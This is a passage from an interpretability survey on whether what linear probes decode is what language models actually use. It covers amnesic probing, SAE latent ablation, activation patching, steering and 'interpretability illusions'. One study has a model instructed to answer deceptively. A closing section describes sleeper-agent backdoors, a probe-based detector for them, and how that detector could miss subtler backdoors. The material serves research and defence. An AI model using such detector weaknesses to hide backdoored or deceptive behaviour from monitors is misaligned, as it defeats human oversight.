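| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found practically no correlation between how accurately a probe decodes a property and how much removing that property harms the model, and concluded that probe accuracy is weak evidence of what a model uses. For example, phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did no harm.

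Phrase boundaries are a good example of this. But the missing correlation is weak evidence, because it rests on only six properties and compares raw accuracies, even though guessing the most common label is already 86% accurate for names. When the properties are ranked by how far the probe beats that guess, the correlation with the damage is 0.77. The damage also follows the number of deleted directions exactly, so it partly measures how much of the activation the researchers destroyed. For grammatical relations, deleting 738 random directions was nearly as harmful.

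Results for single words are more convincing. When BERT guessed hidden words from context, removing information about the 12 parts of speech from its representations lowered its accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the". Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. Removing random directions instead left accuracy at 73% on conjunctions and 84% on determiners. Without the part-of-speech information, BERT often put a noun or verb where a function word belonged, such as "rotate" instead of "and".

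As a further control, Elazar and colleagues tested whether the procedure had removed only the intended property. They gave the correct label back to the model as an extra input and retrained its output step. When the words were hidden from the model, this fully restored accuracy for the 12 parts of speech. For grammatical relations, accuracy reached only 20%, compared with 57% before the removal, so the procedure had also removed much other information.

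The result for phrase boundaries also holds only for the last layer. With hidden words, removing the boundaries from some middle layers lowered accuracy slightly. BERT may use the boundaries in those layers and still encode them later without using them. Similarly, removing parts of speech from around layer 3 was among the most harmful interventions, although probes could read them accurately only near the end of the network.

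### Which latents carry a truth probe's effect

Removing a whole property shows whether a model depends on it, but not which units represent it. One way to explain a linear probe is to list the SAE latents that point in nearly the same direction as the probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a list identifies the latents that affect the model's answers. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct was instructed to answer deceptively when judging factual statements "True" or "False".

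1. They took a known truth direction $w$ in the residual stream at layer 20. It separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98.
2. They ranked the 16,384 latents of an SAE by alignment with the probe, $|w \cdot d_i|$, where $d_i$ is the latent's direction.
3. They made a second ranking by how sensitive the output is to each latent, the average of $|\partial M / \partial f_i|$. Here $f_i$ is the latent's value and $M$ is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False".
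4. They formed three sets of equal size: latents near the top of both rankings, latents near the top of the probe's ranking only, and random latents.
5. They ablated each set by subtracting $\sum_i f_i d_i$ from the activation, let the model run on, and counted how many answers changed.

The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 latents, but that is about 20 times as many as chance would produce.

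Ablating 16 shared latents changed 13% of the model's answers, and ablating 54 changed 27%. Ablating probe-only latents changed 6%, and ablating random latents changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablations had not simply broken it. When the researchers ranked the latents on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, the gap narrowed: shared latents changed 12.2% of answers and probe-only latents changed 8.5%, while random latents still changed 1%.

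The random latents are a weak control because most latents are inactive on any given statement, and removing an inactive latent has no effect. Random latents that fire as often as the chosen ones would have been a fairer control.

A comparison of five sets of 16 latents shows more clearly why the probe's list did poorly.

| How the latents were chosen | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's reading |
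| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment combined with how strongly the latent fires | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| Near the top of both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Alignment only | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Sensitivity only | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the entire probe direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction affects the model's answers. The set in the first row had nearly the same effect, and it was chosen from the probe without any information about the output's sensitivity. The mistake was therefore ranking latents by the probe's weights alone. A latent contributes $f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$ to the probe's reading, so one that aligns exactly with the probe direction but barely fires contributes almost nothing.

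In a run on 800 statements, the ablation changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues take this imbalance as a sign that the shared latents carry evidence for "True". The imbalance is smaller in proportion to the original answers. The model had answered "True" 710 times and "False" 90 times, so 12% of the "True" answers changed and 4% of the "False" ones. The ablation didn't make the model more honest, and it lowered its accuracy from 40% to 33%.

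These results cover one model, one layer, one SAE and one task. The researchers rejected a logistic-regression probe, a common type of linear probe, because the latents most aligned with it depended on the penalty for large weights. Its training accuracy stayed at 98% or higher for every penalty they tried, but the strongest penalty replaced most of the top 30 latents, so similarly accurate probes can suggest quite different explanations.

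### Decoding and steering in four language models

The gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses varies from model to model. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied relations such as "Paris is part of France" in five domains: places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They computed a direction for each category, such as "part of France", and used these directions to calculate two scores. Accuracy is how often the direction that best matches an item's activation belongs to the right category. For the causal score, they subtracted the direction for the right category at every layer, added the one for another category, such as "part of Germany", and checked whether the model then preferred "Germany" to "France".

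| Model | Average accuracy | Average causal score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.78 | 0.30 |

Qwen3 14B was about as decodable as Llama 3.1 8B but much harder to steer. For organisms, its accuracy was 0.80 and its causal score was 0.12. Random changes of the same size almost never succeeded in any of the models, so even the low scores depend on the direction of the change, not only its size. A failed edit doesn't prove that the model ignores the relation, because the model may also retrieve the category in a way that the edit doesn't reach.

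A direction can also work well for reading a model's representations in settings where it works poorly for steering. Sakata and colleagues fitted their method on one domain and tested it on others. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy often stayed fairly high, but the causal score dropped sharply, almost to zero for some pairs of domains. So even when a probe is accurate on a new kind of text, an intervention is still needed to test whether the model uses what the probe finds there.

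When steering worked, it sometimes had effects that a superficial change of wording would not. After the researchers changed only the country of the city of Tiberias, from Israel to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B also ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia as the city's region and Africa above Asia as its continent.

### A truth probe that changed no answers

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) examines cases where a model repeats a falsehood from the prompt. Davide and Collovà used Minerva-7B-Instruct, which was trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text. They selected 25 prompts on which it gave the false answer although the correct one was visible in its middle or later layers. They read those layers with a method that translates activations into words the model is disposed to produce.

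Deleting the direction for the false word in layers 19 to 29 restored the correct answer in 11 of the 25 cases. Deleting a random direction, or one for an unrelated word, restored none. The researchers also trained a linear probe to distinguish prompts with true premises from prompts with false ones. It reached 77% accuracy at layer 10, compared with 50% for guessing. Deleting the probe's direction restored no correct answers and changed the output in only 3 cases.

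Davide and Collovà see this as proof that what a probe can decode need not control what the model writes. The experiment shows that this probe was no use for correcting answers, but it doesn't settle whether earlier layers use the information the probe decodes. They deleted the probe's direction in layers 19 to 29, where its accuracy was only about 61%, and not at layer 10, where it worked best. The two deletions also remove different things. Deleting the direction for one wrong name makes the model less likely to write that name, but deleting a general signal that a premise is false gives the model no obvious reason to switch to the right answer, and might even give it less reason to.

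### Low decodability with a strong effect

A property can also affect a model's output where a probe barely finds it. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes in an image. This kind of model cuts the image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and produces its answer from a separate summary token.

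One test used activation patching, which here meant copying activations between images. Both images contained shape A in the same place, but only one also contained shape B. Copying A's activation from the two-shape image into the one-shape image in the middle layers changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though the visible shapes stayed the same. The token for A evidently contained some information about the total number of shapes.

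| Token and layers | Probe for the total count | Effect of copying the activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape, middle layers | Weak | Changes the answer |
| Shape, last layers | Above 90% | None |
| Summary token, middle layers | About 90% | None |
| Summary token, last layers | High | Changes the answer |

By the last layers, the probes could easily read the count from the shape tokens, but it was too late for those tokens to affect the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly even though the intervention had a strong effect. They had only about 750 training images for 768 coordinates, so a larger dataset or a nonlinear probe might have recovered more. Copying a token also copies everything else it carries, so the effect may not have come from an exact count. In images with more shapes, the same intervention often raised the answer without reaching the right total.

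Decodability and use can come apart during training as well. Quirke and colleagues' German neuron became a good detector before the model relied on it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 properties through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. They measured how sensitive the model's loss is to changes along a probe's directions. If those directions span $k$ of the $d$ dimensions and contain a share $\pi$ of the squared gradient of the loss, the score is

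$$\log_2 \frac{\pi}{k/d} ,$$

minus the same score for a probe trained on random labels. A set of random directions would score zero on average before the subtraction.

For most of the properties, this sensitivity reached its first peak before the point at which decodability rose fastest. For some, such as parts of speech, it then fell while the property remained easy to decode, so the loss can become less sensitive to a direction without any drop in the probe's score. But the measure covers only very small changes to an activation, and in the truth-probe experiment a ranking by gradients alone predicted the effects of ablation poorly.

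### Removing too much or too little

An intervention is informative only if it changes the intended property and leaves other properties unchanged. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures how well interventions do both. The task for BERT is to choose between "lock" and "locks" in sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The intervention should change whether the activation represents the subject, "boy", as singular or plural, without affecting the number of the nearby noun, "keys".

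Separate probes, trained on other data, check the edited activations. Completeness measures how close the probe's reading for the subject comes to the goal. If the goal is "plural" and the probe gives plural a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the goal is to erase number, the probe should give singular and plural 0.5 each, so a probability of 0.9 for plural means a completeness of only 0.2. Selectivity measures how little the reading for the other noun changes. (Hewitt and Liang use the same word for the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and on random ones.) Reliability combines completeness and selectivity the way F1 combines precision and recall.

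| Intervention in the last layer | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch the number, linear method | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Switch the number, best of three nonlinear methods | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Erase the number, method used in amnesic probing | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Erase the number, another linear method | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Linear switching uses the same classifiers as amnesic probing, but it pushes the activation to the other side of their boundaries instead of removing the directions they use. No method was reliable in every layer. The nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9.

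Canby and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in erasure itself. Swapping "boy" for "boys" gives a real sentence with the other number, but every English noun is either singular or plural, so an activation with number erased doesn't correspond to any input the model has processed. The probes used to check the erasure weren't trained on such activations either, so the low completeness scores may partly be due to measurement error. Both possibilities are reasons to prefer replacing a value with one from another input, as in the example with two copies.

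More reliable interventions generally had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb, which suggests that some null results in the literature come from weak interventions. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same measures to Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M. It introduced a switching method that reached perfect completeness and, on most tasks, higher reliability than the older methods. These scores still come from probes, so they measure what a probe, rather than the model, can read after the edit.

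### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also succeed for a misleading reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output. It has three hidden units,

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 .$$

The first unit contains $x$ but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third transmits the input.

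Suppose a researcher runs the network on $x = 1$ and copies in the activation for $x = 5$, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units. The original activation is $(1, 0, 1)$ and the other is $(5, 0, 5)$. The patch splits the first unit's difference of 4 equally between the first two units, which gives $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is then $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for the input $x = 5$. The patch produces this output by using the variation in the unconnected first unit to switch on the dormant second unit, but the researcher might wrongly conclude that this direction normally carries $x$ to the output.

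Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go somewhere and John gives something to someone, so the correct next word is "Mary". The researchers searched for directions that carry the order of the two names. In the table, 100% means that the patch removed the model's average preference for the correct name.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference |
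| --- | --- |
| Best direction among the neurons of MLP layer 8 | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its unconnected part | 13.5% |
| All neurons of that layer | −8% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its unconnected part | 127.5% |

Patching a single direction in the MLP had a large effect, but patching the whole layer had none of the intended effect. That is suspicious, because the whole-layer patch includes the single direction. The residual-stream direction passed the same check easily. This illusion can easily arise in GPT-2 small's MLP neurons, because at least 2,304 of the layer's 3,072 dimensions have no effect on its output.

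Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that the check of removing the unconnected part also rejects the third unit, which is the correct answer in the tiny network. Patching that unit alone gives 5, as it should, but removing the part of its direction that cannot affect the output lowers the result to 1.8. They regard the effects that Makelov et al. call illusions as facts about how networks spread information over units. They also point out that the MLP direction changed GPT-2's actual answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find relevant structure.

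The reply weakens that check, but the contrast between one direction and the whole layer still needs an explanation. Makelov and colleagues mention the possible explanation that the layer might contain two directions that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel out, though they consider this unlikely to be common. Either way, ordinary text would not produce the patched activation.

Threshold tests on neurons have a small advantage because the illusion requires a direction that mixes units. In the tiny network, patching any single unit correctly shows whether the network uses it. An SAE latent mixes neurons or residual-stream coordinates, so changing one is riskier. A successful edit also needs a baseline, since edits using SAEs whose directions stayed close to their random starting values were about as effective at changing facts as edits using fully trained SAEs.

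Ablation has a related weakness. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that some parts of a model are normally inactive but take over when a researcher removes another part. This resembles the example with two copies, except that the second copy appears only after the first is removed. In their advice on amnesic probing, Barez and colleagues say that unchanged performance doesn't establish that the information is unused.

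### When a correlate is enough

A detector doesn't need to identify a cause. In the two-number model, a test on $b$ predicts the answer 95% of the time, which may be enough for monitoring the model. Barez and colleagues defend probes on these grounds, using an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024). The experiment studied a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger, such as a particular year in the prompt, causes harmful behaviour.

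MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector without any examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. They paired a question, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, with the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted the model's average activation for "no" from its average for "yes". Scoring activations along the resulting direction identified triggered behaviour with an AUC above 0.99. They suggest that triggered and ordinary activations lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. The direction may therefore be little help in explaining how the behaviour works, and the same detector could miss a backdoor that changes the activations less.

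The correlation also has to hold wherever the detector is used. If $b$ agrees with $a$ on only 60% of a new set of inputs, a test on $b$ will be only 60% accurate there, even though the model works as before and a test on $a$ would still always be right. Bricken and colleagues' latent for academic formatting was a correlate that could fail in this way.

For some purposes, it is enough to know that a probe can decode a property. If an activation reveals private information about a user, anyone with access to the activation might extract that information, even if the model never uses it. Barez and colleagues consider auditing activations for such information a proper use of probes, along with comparing layers and selecting cases for closer study. They advise against judging a model's safety from probes alone and against treating a low score as proof that a property is absent.

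They consider probes most productive as a source of hypotheses. The experiments here support that view, even though decodability doesn't establish causality. Among Quirke and colleagues' German-detecting neurons, the best detector also had the largest effect. For the truth probe, intervening on latents that ranked high on both alignment and sensitivity changed about twice as many answers as intervening on those chosen by sensitivity alone, so the probe helped identify where to intervene.

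A threshold test involves only one coordinate and a cut-off, so the hypothesis that the model uses it is especially specific. To check this, a researcher can take a text on one side of the cut-off and replace the coordinate's value with one from a similar text on the other side. The new value is then within the coordinate's normal range, though its combination with the other coordinates may still be unusual. If the model's output changes, the researcher can make the same kind of replacement in other, equally active coordinates to see whether the effect is specific to this one. If the output doesn't change, the researcher can replace several correlated coordinates together before concluding that the model doesn't use them. For a tree, the researcher needs to test each split separately, on the texts that reach it.
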